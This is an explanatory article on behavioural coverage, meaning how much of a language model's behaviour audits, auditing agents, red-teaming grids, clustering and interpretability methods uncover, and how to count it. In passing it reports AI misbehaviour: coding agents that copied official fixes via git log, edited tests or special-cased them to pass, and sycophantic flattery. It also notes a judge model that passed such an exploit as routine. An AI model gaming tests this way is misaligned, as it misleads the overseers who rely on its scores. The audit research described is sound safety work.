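# Behavioural coverage: measuring how much of a model's behaviour a discovery method has found

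## Behaviours, repertoires and the question of what a search has missed

Behavioural coverage is the share of a language model's behaviours that a search has found. A language model is a program that continues text, and companies use such models to build chatbots and software agents. Developers train a large network on text, then on examples and ratings of good answers, rather than programming its behaviour line by line, so the model does many things that nobody specified or expected. To find these behaviours, researchers try unusual prompts, run automated auditors (other models that hold probing conversations with the one under test), and read or alter the numbers inside the network. Coverage compares what they find with everything the model does, including the behaviours they missed.

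Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, audited Claude Opus 4 before release for tendencies such as flattering users or pursuing hidden goals. Its researchers believed they understood this model's tendencies better than those of any earlier one. In July 2025 they still asked, "Did our audit catch everything?", and they had no way to rule out serious problems the audit had missed.

Most searches probably miss some of a model's behaviours. When Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri, it said that models have far more potential behaviours than researchers can test by hand. OpenAI expects some failures, which it calls "unknown unknowns", to appear only under the full range of real-world use. Neither company estimates how many behaviours remain undiscovered.

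### One prompt, many responses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The operator can set a temperature, which rescales the scores before the draw. At zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding), and higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. The operator can also set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Each draw depends on all the earlier tokens, so one unlikely word near the start can turn a refusal into an answer.

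Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often models respond differently to the same harmful request. Four fairly small open models each received 876 requests at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature, for a total of 20 responses per prompt and model. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 fully compliant responses. Even under greedy decoding, 5–12% of prompts changed label between seeds, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and labelling noise.

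Whether a prompt "produces" a behaviour is a matter of degree. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term elicitation probability for the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt shows the behaviour. They found many prompts for which it is small but above zero. If this probability is $p$, then $n$ tries show the behaviour at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.001$, that is about 10% after a hundred tries and nearly 100% after ten thousand. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when a probability is well below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ almost always contains no instances, so it cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from a far smaller one.

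### What a behaviour is

A *behaviour* is a describable pattern in what a model does, together with the conditions under which it occurs. For example, "refuses to reproduce song lyrics when the user asks for the whole text" is a behaviour because someone else could set up the conditions and check, whereas "refuses" alone leaves out the conditions.

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, define behaviour formally. They write a model as a function $M: X \times R \to Y$ from an input and a source of randomness to an output. A behaviour is a simpler function $B: X \to F$ that predicts some limited aspect of the output from the same input, such as whether the response will get stuck repeating itself. The conditions under which a behaviour appears enter through $X$, and they can vary in many ways. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability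 (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, treat a model's behaviour as its moves in a conversation, including its tool calls, and list four things a researcher can vary: the model's weights and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation is still in the model's context. A pattern that holds under one combination of these may not hold under another.

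The *repertoire* is the full set of behaviours a model can show under a stated range of inputs and interventions. A *discovery method* is any procedure that takes a model and returns candidate behaviours, and a *catalogue* is the list of distinct behaviours that a search has found. Students of animal behaviour have long kept similar catalogues, called ethograms. These describe a posture as "head forward" rather than "threat display", because an observer can see the posture but has to guess its purpose. The same practice helps with language models, since "gives a figure that differs from the one its search tool returned" is easier to check than "lies".

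### Capabilities, propensities and features

A capability is what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A propensity is what a model tends to do, and how often. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test that offers models dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found that propensity was largely independent of capability, and that more capable models were not inherently safer.

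*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) draws a mathematical distinction between capabilities and propensities. More capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. The paper's example is a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 (expected value \$15) and a 1% chance of \$500 (expected value \$5). A very cautious model takes the certain \$10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of \$500, so both give up expected value even if their arithmetic is perfect. An audit that tested only arithmetic would miss this. For coverage, a behaviour belongs to the repertoire whether the model shows it every time or once in a million responses, but the propensity largely determines how long a search takes to find it.

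An internal feature is something in the network that represents a concept. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Many researchers work from the hypothesis, set out in *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change what the model does. A common way to compute one, described in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), is to run the model on pairs of texts with and without the wanted behaviour, subtract one set of activations from the other, and average the differences. Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors work on average, but that their effect varies from sample to sample and is unreliable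 for many behaviours.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations in a more readable form. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it turns a list $h$ of $D$ numbers into a much longer list $z$ of $K$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. It can then approximately rebuild $h$ from $z$. Each position in $z$ is a candidate feature. Researchers interpret it by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly, or by changing its value and observing the model's output.

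Counting features is not the same as counting behaviours, because a network could represent whether a sentence is true without that representation guiding its answers. What researchers find also depends partly on what they choose to look for. Friedman and Duede give the example of models trained on moves in the board game Othello, where looking in the activations for "black square" and "white square" gives very different results from looking for "my turn" and "your turn".

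A *judge* is a model or person that decides whether a response shows a given behaviour. Judges disagree, and for one of Larsen's models, 32% of prompts had changing labels with one judge and 27% with another. An *implanted behaviour* is one that researchers put into a test model so that they can score a search against a known answer. For example, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it blind. The auditing agents of July 2025 were also tested on implanted behaviours, though Anthropic cautions that artificial behaviours may not resemble those of real models.

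### A numerator without a denominator

Outside such test models, a search usually produces only a list of behaviours. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1,300 behavioural patterns. The same list would represent about 65% coverage if the models' repertoire held 2,000 patterns of comparable size, but about 1.3% if it held 100,000. Calculating coverage requires the size of the whole repertoire, which the list doesn't provide. A longer list doesn't establish that coverage is high either, since it may come from a longer search or from splitting the same findings more finely.

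Coverage can be calculated when the denominator is known, as in *PROBE* (2026). An auditing model tries to make a tool-using agent break any of 20 written policies, and the score is the fraction of policies that the agent broke at least once in 50 episodes. Breaking 12 of them scores 60%, and breaking the same one again adds nothing. This is a proper coverage figure because someone wrote the policies down beforehand, but it measures coverage of those policies only. If the agent did something harmful that no policy mentioned, the score would not change.

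Biologists who study birdsong also don't know the total they are sampling from. Harris, Wilson and colleagues compare techniques for estimating how many vocalisations an individual bird has, which interests researchers because in some species the number correlates with brain size or social behaviour. They have to estimate it because recordings long enough to capture every vocalisation are hard to obtain and analyse. Language models are much easier to record, but unlike birds, which sing unprompted, they respond to what someone gives them, so the researcher's choice of prompts determines which part of the repertoire can appear.

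People sometimes use "coverage" for a different quantity, namely how much of a model's output an explanation accounts for. Holtzman and colleagues measure this with mutual information,

$$I(M(X,R);\,B(X)) = H(M(X,R)) - H(M(X,R)\mid B(X)),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the number of bits that knowing the behaviour $B$ saves someone who has to predict the output. A researcher could score well here by explaining exactly when a model copies phrases from its prompt, and have no idea what else the model does. The measure has an odd extreme, too, which Holtzman and colleagues point out: for a model without randomness, the most "explanatory" behaviour is a copy of the model itself, which predicts everything and clarifies nothing. Behavioural coverage concerns the behaviours that nobody has described yet, however well or badly researchers understand the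 ones on the list.

### Searching with and without a named target

*Supervised discovery* is a search for behaviours that someone has named or given examples of beforehand. *Unsupervised discovery* has no target behaviour and reports whatever patterns it finds. The difference is like that between searching a house for lost keys and looking around it as a potential buyer, noting whatever seems off, such as a damp patch or a door that sticks.

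Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) report in *Hodoscope* that some AI agents on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software, used the command `git log` to find the official fix in the project's history and copy it. When they showed one such action to a strong judge, Claude Opus 4.6, it passed the action as "a routine investigation step". The judge flagged the action only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

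Their own tool, Hodoscope, starts without a description of misbehaviour. It summarises every action that agents take, places similar actions near one another on a map, and highlights regions where one group of agents is over-represented. A person then reads a few actions from each region. In one set of runs, the `git log` lookups made up only 79 of 4,006 actions but still formed a visible cluster. On another coding test, Commit0, Hodoscope exposed a similar, previously unknown loophole. After the maintainers closed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

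A search with no named target still makes assumptions. Hodoscope highlights differences between groups, so it would probably miss a trick that every group used equally often. Work on model internals also divides into supervised and unsupervised methods. The averaging method for making steering vectors is supervised, because someone has to supply the pairs of texts. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes an unsupervised alternative, which trains vectors to change the model's later activations as much as possible. The researcher then observes what the model does.

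A supervised search starts with a list of target behaviours, so we can calculate what fraction of them it finds. Even if it finds them all, the model may have any number of behaviours that are not on the list. An unsupervised search can find such behaviours, but there is no complete list to score it against. Zhong and colleagues therefore report how many actions a reviewer reads before reaching the first confirmed problem. This is a useful measure of speed, but it does not show how many problems remain.

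### What a coverage figure needs

To calculate what fraction of a model's behaviours a catalogue covers, a researcher must know what counts as one behaviour, how many there are in total, and the range of inputs over which that total is defined. All three are generally unknown.

Deciding what counts as one behaviour is a problem even for quite clear findings. Hodoscope separated several ways that agents cheated on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, including editing the tests and writing special cases to satisfy them. A reader could count these as one behaviour, "cheats on impossible tasks", or as several. Holtzman and colleagues want broad categories and reject counting a new behaviour for every prompt that gets a slightly different response. Friedman and Duede mostly agree, but they think some research questions need finer categories and would leave the matter more open.

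Even if everyone agreed on a unit of behaviour, researchers would still have to estimate the size of the repertoire, since nobody can try every input or sample each one often enough to catch its rare responses. They have only indirect evidence, such as the number of *singletons*, which are behaviours the search found exactly once.

Coverage also depends on which inputs researchers consider. Holtzman and colleagues contrast the texts people actually write with a uniform distribution over all possible strings, most of which are gibberish. A model may have many behaviours on those random strings that no user will ever meet. Interventions such as steering vectors may also bring out behaviours that no ordinary prompt would, and researchers have to decide whether to include these in the denominator, the total number of behaviours to be found. Two teams could study the same model, agree on every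 finding, and still report very different coverage because one of them counted only behaviours that ordinary users might see.

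## Deciding when two findings are the same behaviour

A search produces transcripts, sometimes thousands of them. Before researchers can count behaviours, they have to decide which transcripts show the same one. They usually describe each finding, compare and group the descriptions, check the groups and merge duplicates. Language models now do much of this work, and each step can change the number of behaviours counted.

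### From transcripts to a catalogue

First, a model reads each transcript and writes a short description. If it writes only "praises the user", different kinds of praise become one entry before anyone has compared them. A description as specific as "calls the user's second draft a masterpiece" makes nearly every transcript look new. The model may also find several behaviours in the same material. *Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* (2026), which compares several runs of the same task, lets its describing model return more than one behaviour per task, so a more thorough model produces a longer list.

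An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then compute the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They count two descriptions as the same behaviour if their similarity is above a chosen threshold, but a threshold that looks sensible can be wrong. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) picked out pairs of model replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. A catalogue that merged everything above 0.8 could therefore lose real differences, while one with a much stricter threshold would list paraphrases of one finding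 as separate behaviours.

Grouping can change the count even more. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on the same 2,150 replies to "Write a metaphor involving time". One gave 4 clusters, another gave 5, and the third gave 42 or 44, depending on how many embedding dimensions it used. A language model that noted what each reply compared time to listed 144 different things. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 1,253 test questions by a mix of each question's wording and which models failed it. Changing the mix gave from 8 to 25 clusters. With the wording alone, the program left 45% of the questions outside every cluster, so a catalogue made that way would omit them.

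When a language model does the grouping, its instructions can largely determine the number of groups. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sets a maximum number of categories, forbids vague ones such as "Other", and lets the model skip ambiguous items. In *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026), a reviewer model chooses between candidate groupings partly by how fine-grained they are. The paper also warns that near-identical descriptions from the same question can pull clusters towards themselves.

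A judge then checks whether the members of each group belong together. Saban had a second model check an earlier set of 15 clusters, and that model agreed with only 54.7% of the memberships it checked. Agreement was 93.3% for arithmetic clusters and 30.0% for the pieces of the largest cluster. A strict judge would break up a cluster like this that a lenient one would leave alone, which would probably raise the count.

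Finally, a model merges groups that describe the same thing. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) deliberately starts with too many clusters, then asks a model whether to merge them, one pair at a time, until it rejects every merger. The wording of the prompt matters. *DRACULA* (2026), a study of what users want from research agents, tells the model to prefer one merged cluster to many tiny ones, whereas *Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* keeps related but distinct behaviours separate. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report their own learned quirks, has a model group many guesses about a quirk and keep at most two that fit no group. That rule suits identifying one quirk, but in a catalogue it would delete most of the singletons.

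The number of clusters may also depend partly on how much data was clustered. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found that models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures (a correlation of 0.864) and took this to mean that they fail in more varied ways. That may be true, but these models also supply more failures to cluster, and clustering programs often find more clusters in more data. Comparing equal numbers of failures from each model would help separate the two explanations.

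### How splitting changes the score

Suppose a model has two behaviours, flattery and invented citations, and a search finds only the flattery. Its coverage is 1 of 2, or 50%. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) divides flattery into praise for the user as a person, for the way they worked and for the result. If we count these as separate behaviours and the search's transcripts contain all three, coverage rises to 3 of 4, or 75%, without any new prompts. Splitting the invented citations instead would lower coverage.

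| Units | Found | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery; invented citations | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Three kinds of flattery; invented citations | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Flattery; three kinds of invented citation | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Three kinds of each | 3 | 6 | 50% |

If researchers split what they found into $k$ parts and what they missed into $m$ parts, coverage is $k/(k+m)$. They can push this as close to 0 or 100% as they like by choosing how finely to split each.

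In practice, the error probably tends to make coverage look too high. Researchers can split the behaviours they found because their transcripts show differences, but they count a behaviour that nobody has found as one, if they count it at all. *Sycophantic Praise* could report that most of the flattery it found was praise for results only because it had examples to sort. Writing down the splitting rule before the search would help, as long as researchers apply it equally to the behaviours the search missed.

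### Why counting vectors and features doesn't help

Counting something inside the network, such as steering vectors, avoids these judgements but can greatly overstate the number of behaviours. A 2024 experiment on a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, started from a steering vector, found without a target behaviour, that made the model answer in Python. The experimenter then trained a second vector to have the same effect on later activations while staying orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on. More than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors made the model write code, which anyone reading the replies would probably count as one behaviour. When asked how to build a bomb, for example, the model would write a Python class named Bomb.

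Several explanations are possible, but none is established. The model may store a common concept like code many times so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with its other concepts, though the experimenter doubted that this would take 800 copies. Or the vectors may be artificial inputs unlike anything the model produces by itself. The original vector had length 7, but later ones needed lengths of around 20, and some of these stopped working when he shortened them to 7.

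A third possibility is that every vector contains a little of one true "code" direction and a lot of irrelevant material. If $n$ mutually orthogonal vectors each have cosine similarity $c$ with the same direction, then $nc^2 \le 1$, so for 800 vectors $c$ can be at most about 0.035. Some evidence supports a shared component. The plain average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal, but averages rescaled to the length of the individual vectors produced code. But if the effect were proportional to the shared component, the plain average should have worked too.

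Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect many vectors with the same effect. For a small intervention, adding a vector $v$ to the activations changes the output scores by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each score is to each activation. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

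$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ do the same thing. When they added random orthogonal vectors to steering vectors for five traits, the measured trait changed on average by only about 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in another. The original vector was still present in every sum, though, so this is a weaker result than finding 800 separate vectors that each work alone.

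Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, made steering vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, with no cosine similarity above 0.086. Yet in 50 test scenarios, all five mainly made the agent ask the user less often. The persistence vector raised the measure of autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and lowered persistence by 0.52. Yap concludes that the five traits reduce to one "agency axis", which runs from deferring to the user to acting alone.

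Part of this result comes from the measurements. As Yap points out, the scores for autonomy and deference are opposites by construction, since both depend on whether the agent asked the user anything. An agent that does nothing also scores as autonomous, and the persistence and risk vectors mostly just stopped the agent from asking questions. The other three vectors led to different kinds of action. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, while under the tool-use vector 88% were web searches. A researcher could reasonably count one behaviour or three, and the angles between the vectors don't show which count is right.

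Counting the features of a sparse autoencoder has a similar problem, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. In *feature splitting*, a small dictionary has one feature for a broad concept and a larger dictionary has several narrow ones instead. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a network that represents a text about dogs as $a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{dog}}$ and a text about cats as $a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{cat}}$. An autoencoder with room for one feature learns roughly $a_{\text{pet}}$, which is active for both texts. With room for two, it learns the two sums, because each text then needs only one active feature, and it no longer has a feature for pets in general. With room for three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately.

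In *absorption*, the general feature remains but stops activating on inputs that a narrower feature now covers. Peng and colleagues tracked a feature for the prefix "a" across dictionaries of different sizes. It was active on 96% of the "ab" examples in a dictionary with 512 entries, but on only 24% in a dictionary with 2,048 entries, which also had a feature for "ab". The figure rose back to 95% in a dictionary with 131,072 entries.

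Peng and colleagues argue that such lost features return when a dictionary is large enough and allows enough features to be active at once. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained. They worked with embedding models, so the result may not hold for chat models. Some of these features, however stable, are topics rather than behaviours, such as potatoes, hash browns and John Coltrane.

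### Possible rules for sameness

Researchers therefore need a rule for when two findings are the same. One hard case is a behaviour with two triggers. Chowdhury and colleagues, who formed their patterns by clustering similar prompts, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. If it also answered in Russian when asked about chess in English, researchers would have to decide whether the search had found one behaviour or two.

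The simplest rule is that findings with the same description are the same behaviour. Two findings might both be described as "answers English questions in Russian". But a behaviour includes its conditions, and if one description adds "about lifeboats" and the other adds "about chess", the rule counts two behaviours. The result therefore depends on how much detail the describer includes. Describing only the reply can also hide differences between findings. If a user proposes an answer to a sum and the model repeats it, "agrees with the user" fits whether the user is right or wrong. The reply is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees in order to please, only if the user is wrong and the model could have given the correct answer.

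Another rule is to count two findings as the same behaviour if they respond in the same way to changes in the prompts. Adding "answer in English" might stop the Russian in both cases, whereas replacing the lifeboat with a burning house could affect only the first. Researchers can check this by experiment, but the answer depends on which changes they try. Saban's method, which compares questions by which models fail them, is a version of this rule with different models in place of different prompts. It can't distinguish between questions that every model fails. One of his clusters contains 162 test items from long conversations that all five models failed every time, although the items include problems with ambiguity, style and accumulating constraints.

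Researchers with access to a model's internals can ask whether two findings have the same internal cause. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed activation directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, mainly from simple arithmetic and factual questions. When they added the sycophantic agreement direction to the activations, the model agreed with more false claims, while its genuine agreement and praise hardly changed. The other two directions were similarly selective. Classified by internal cause, these are three separate behaviours, although the two kinds of agreement can look identical in the model's output.

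However, the answer depends on which layer researchers examine. The directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers, but only about 0.07 by layer 25. The Russian replies could likewise have separate causes early in the network, where it detects lifeboats or chess, and a shared cause later, where it sets the language of the reply. Different vectors can also produce what looks like one behaviour, as with the 800 coding vectors.

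A developer may naturally treat two findings as the same behaviour if one remedy fixes both. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models can have the same sycophancy score for different reasons, one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict, and may then need different fixes. But under this rule, the number of behaviours depends on the remedy. A filter that blocks lifeboat questions leaves the chess problem, so there are two behaviours. Training the model to reply in the user's language might fix both, which would make them one. Switching the model off would fix every problem, so all of them would count as one behaviour. Researchers also usually don't know what will fix a behaviour when they first find it.

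Changing the prompts seems the most practical test for building a catalogue, because anyone who can query the model can run it straight away and others can repeat it. Internal causes and remedies can later show that an entry needs splitting.

### Counts that discount near-duplicates

These rules all require a yes or no. Another approach is to let repeated or similar findings add less than one each to the count. Ecologists do this with Hill numbers, which give the number of equally common species that would be as diverse as the uneven population they observed. If behaviour $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the findings, the Hill number of order $q$ is

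$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}, \qquad D_1 = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

with the second formula for the case $q = 1$, where the first is undefined. At $q = 0$ every behaviour counts fully, and higher values give rare ones less weight. Suppose ten findings consist of eight cases of flattery, one invented citation and one switch of language. Then $D_0 = 3$, $D_1 \approx 1.89$ and $D_2 \approx 1.52$. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own set of 750 metaphors for time, a model found 37 different comparisons, but 80.5% of the replies used a river, and $D_1$ was only 6.23.

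Hill numbers still require someone to sort the findings into groups. The Vendi score uses the similarities between findings instead. Researchers put the similarities of $n$ findings into a table $K$, with 1 for each finding compared with itself, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which show how the collection divides among independent directions. The score is

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

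For example, suppose two cases of flattery have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and one invented citation has a similarity of 0 to both. The eigenvalues are 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033, and the score is about 2.16. The score would be 3 if the two cases of flattery had a similarity of 0, and about 1.89 if they were identical, which is the same as $D_1$ for shares of two thirds and one third.

The Vendi score avoids a sharp threshold, but it still depends on the measure of similarity, and embeddings can place different ideas close together. Both measures also depend on both the number of behaviours and how often each turned up, which is a problem for coverage. If the search above finds ten more cases of flattery, $D_1$ falls from 1.89 to 1.48, although the catalogue still contains the same behaviours. Researchers can avoid this by entering each distinct description once before computing the Vendi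 score. The score then measures how varied the catalogue is, and a rare but dangerous behaviour counts as much as a common one.

### Whether to fix the categories in advance

A fixed taxonomy, a list of categories agreed on before the search, prevents much of this. Nobody can raise a score by splitting flattery into several behaviours afterwards, two teams can compare results, and the total is known, as with the 20 written policies in PROBE. It also makes researchers decide how broad each category is. The list *Rare LLM behaviours*, which invites readers to add to it, includes both some GPT-5 models' tendency to mention goblins in metaphors and the general sycophancy of GPT-4o. It makes little sense to count each as one behaviour, because the second is much broader.

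The argument against a fixed list is that it has no place for behaviours nobody expected, which are what the most important searches look for. If the list has no category for goblins, a judge must either drop the finding or file it under something like "odd style", where readers won't see what was found. Whether a grouping is right or wrong also depends on the research question, according to Stanford Medicine's *Grouping Behaviors*, a guide for people who record animal behaviour. In a study of social life, sleeping in a group belongs with the social behaviours, but a general record of how animals spend their day needs a different grouping.

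A reasonable compromise is to fix a short list of broad categories, let searchers add new ones, and list narrower entries under each. In the example with flattery and invented citations, a team would report finding 1 of 2 broad categories and 3 of 4 narrower entries. If it also published the transcripts, another team could regroup them and calculate its own figure.

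## Ways to define coverage

Researchers who agree on a list of behaviours can still disagree about how much of it a search has covered. They can count the behaviours the search found, weight each by how often it occurs or how much harm it does, or divide possible behaviour into a grid and count the cells where the search found at least one behaviour.

### Counting behaviours, occurrences and harm

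Let $R$ be the repertoire and $F$ the part of it that a search has found. *Count coverage* is the number of behaviours found divided by the total:

$$C_{\text{count}} = \frac{|F|}{|R|}.$$

Coverage can be defined as the share of a model's distinct behaviours that researchers have described. Calculating this share requires knowing how many distinct behaviours the model has. This definition gives equal weight to a habit that users see every day and a lapse that occurs once in a million replies.

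*Mass coverage* takes frequency into account. If behaviour $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all occurrences under a stated distribution of inputs, then

$$C_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{i \in F} p_i, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{i \in R} p_i = 1.$$

Coverage can mean the chance that the next behaviour a user meets is already in the catalogue. To estimate it, researchers need to know the input distribution, but they don't need a complete list of behaviours. Good–Turing estimation, for example, uses the number of behaviours seen exactly once to estimate the total probability of the behaviours the search missed.

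Real searches also return candidates that are not behaviours. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) addresses the same problem in AI systems that generate and check new discoveries, such as proofs. It divides the probability of the next candidate into three parts: $A$ for genuine items already found, $M$ for genuine items not yet found, and $U$ for invalid items, with $A + M + U = 1$. For behaviours, mass coverage is $A/(A+M)$. If 34% of candidates are known behaviours, 6% are new behaviours and 60% are invalid, mass coverage is 0.34/0.40, or 85%.

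*Severity-weighted coverage* gives each behaviour a weight $s_i$ for the harm it could do:

$$C_{\text{sev}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} s_i}{\sum_{i \in R} s_i}.$$

Harm-weighted coverage is the share of total potential harm that comes from behaviours already found. It is the hardest of the three definitions to compute, because it requires rating the severity of behaviours that nobody has seen.

Suppose a model has ten behaviours. Two are common, with 40% of occurrences each, and eight are rare, with 2.5% each. A search finds both common behaviours and two of the rare ones. One of the six it missed has a severity of 100, and the other nine behaviours each have a severity of 1.

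| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count coverage | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| Mass coverage | 40% + 40% + 2.5% + 2.5% | 85% |
| Severity-weighted coverage | 4 / 109 | about 4% |

If the search had found the severe behaviour instead of one of the mild rare ones, count and mass coverage would stay the same, but severity-weighted coverage would be 103/109, or about 94%. Researchers can also multiply severity by frequency, which measures the harm users can expect rather than the harm that is possible. In the original example this gives $0.85/3.475$, or about 24%, because the severe behaviour is rare.

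Most published counts treat all failures alike. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026), a study of ordinary software, points out that its measure gives a failure in checkout payments the same weight as a failure to look up a product number, and leaves severity weights for future work. Severity weights are open to dispute because no experiment can settle which values are right. Changing the 100 in the example to 10 would raise severity-weighted coverage from 4% to 21%.

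A high coverage figure also does not limit how severe the worst missed behaviour can be. Shihab and Afrin (2026) prove this in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* for searches that divide possible attacks into cells. Unless a search has covered every cell, the most severe one may be among those it missed. They also simulated a grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the worst was 1, and reduced the severity of every cell the search reached to almost zero. As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the worst remaining severity stayed at 0.95. At 96% coverage, it was still 0.62.

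To limit the worst case, Shihab and Afrin must also assume that similar attacks do similar amounts of harm. If severity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between attacks, every tested attack has a severity of at most $\varepsilon$, and every possible attack is within $r$ of a tested one, then no attack can have a severity above $\varepsilon + Lr$. For language models, this would require a meaningful distance between prompts and a believable value of $L$. Changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer, so $L$ may be too large for the limit to be useful.

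### Grids of predefined behaviour

*Archive coverage* avoids the unknown list of behaviours by replacing it with a grid. Researchers choose a few dimensions, divide each into steps, and measure

$$C_{\text{archive}} = \frac{\text{number of cells filled}}{\text{number of cells that can be filled}}.$$

Coverage can be defined as the share of predefined combinations of dimension values for which the search has found at least one example. Calculating it requires knowing the dimensions and which combinations are possible.

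The idea comes from robotics, where "behavioural repertoire" is a technical term. In *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, Cully and Mouret (2013) wanted a six-legged robot to walk in every direction. Researchers usually used evolutionary algorithms, which improve designs by repeated random variation and selection, to find a single fast way of walking straight ahead. These algorithms discarded many controllers (programs that move the legs) that made the robot turn. Cully and Mouret's algorithm instead saved a controller if it took the robot somewhere sufficiently far from where earlier ones had taken it, and replaced it if a better controller reached the same place. One run produced several hundred controllers, which together formed the robot's repertoire.

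Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, turned this into a simpler general method, MAP-Elites. Methods of this kind are called quality-diversity search, because they look for good solutions of many different types. To design robots, for example, a user might choose speed as the measure of quality, and height and weight as the dimensions of the grid. The program generates some random designs, tests them, and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. It then picks a filled cell at random, makes a slightly altered copy of the design in it, and tests the copy. If the copy's cell is empty, the program puts the copy there; otherwise, it keeps only the faster of the two designs. The program repeats these steps until the computing budget runs out.

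A cell may stay empty because no such robot can exist or because the search failed to find one. Mouret and Clune didn't know how many cells could be filled, so they used the number filled by at least one run of any method they compared. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it overstates coverage if all the methods miss the same cells. With only one method and one run, coverage would be 100% by definition.

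*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) adapted MAP-Elites to prompts meant to make language models misbehave. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses a grid with the type of harm, such as violent crime, on one axis and the style of attack, such as role play, on the other. This kind of search alters prompts instead of robots, and uses a judge's score for the model's reply instead of speed.

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) measures "behavioral coverage" as the share of cells filled in a 625-cell grid. It reports 63% for Llama-3-8B, 36% for GPT-OSS-20B and 72% for GPT-5-Mini. However, both axes of the grid describe the prompt, one by how indirectly it makes a request and the other by how much authority the writer claims. A prompt fills an empty cell whatever the model replies, so a model that gave the same answer to everything could still reach 100%. GPT-5-Mini had the highest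 coverage, but none of its replies passed the threshold for harm.

Shihab and Afrin separate visitation coverage, the share of cells where the search tested something, from exploit coverage, the share where it found a confirmed problem. On Munshi and colleagues' grid, the search found harmful replies in 370 cells for Llama-3-8B and 146 for GPT-OSS-20B, so exploit coverage was 59% and 23%. It was 0% for GPT-5-Mini. Neither measure gives the share of a model's problems that the search found. Low exploit coverage can mean that the search was poor or that the model has few problems.

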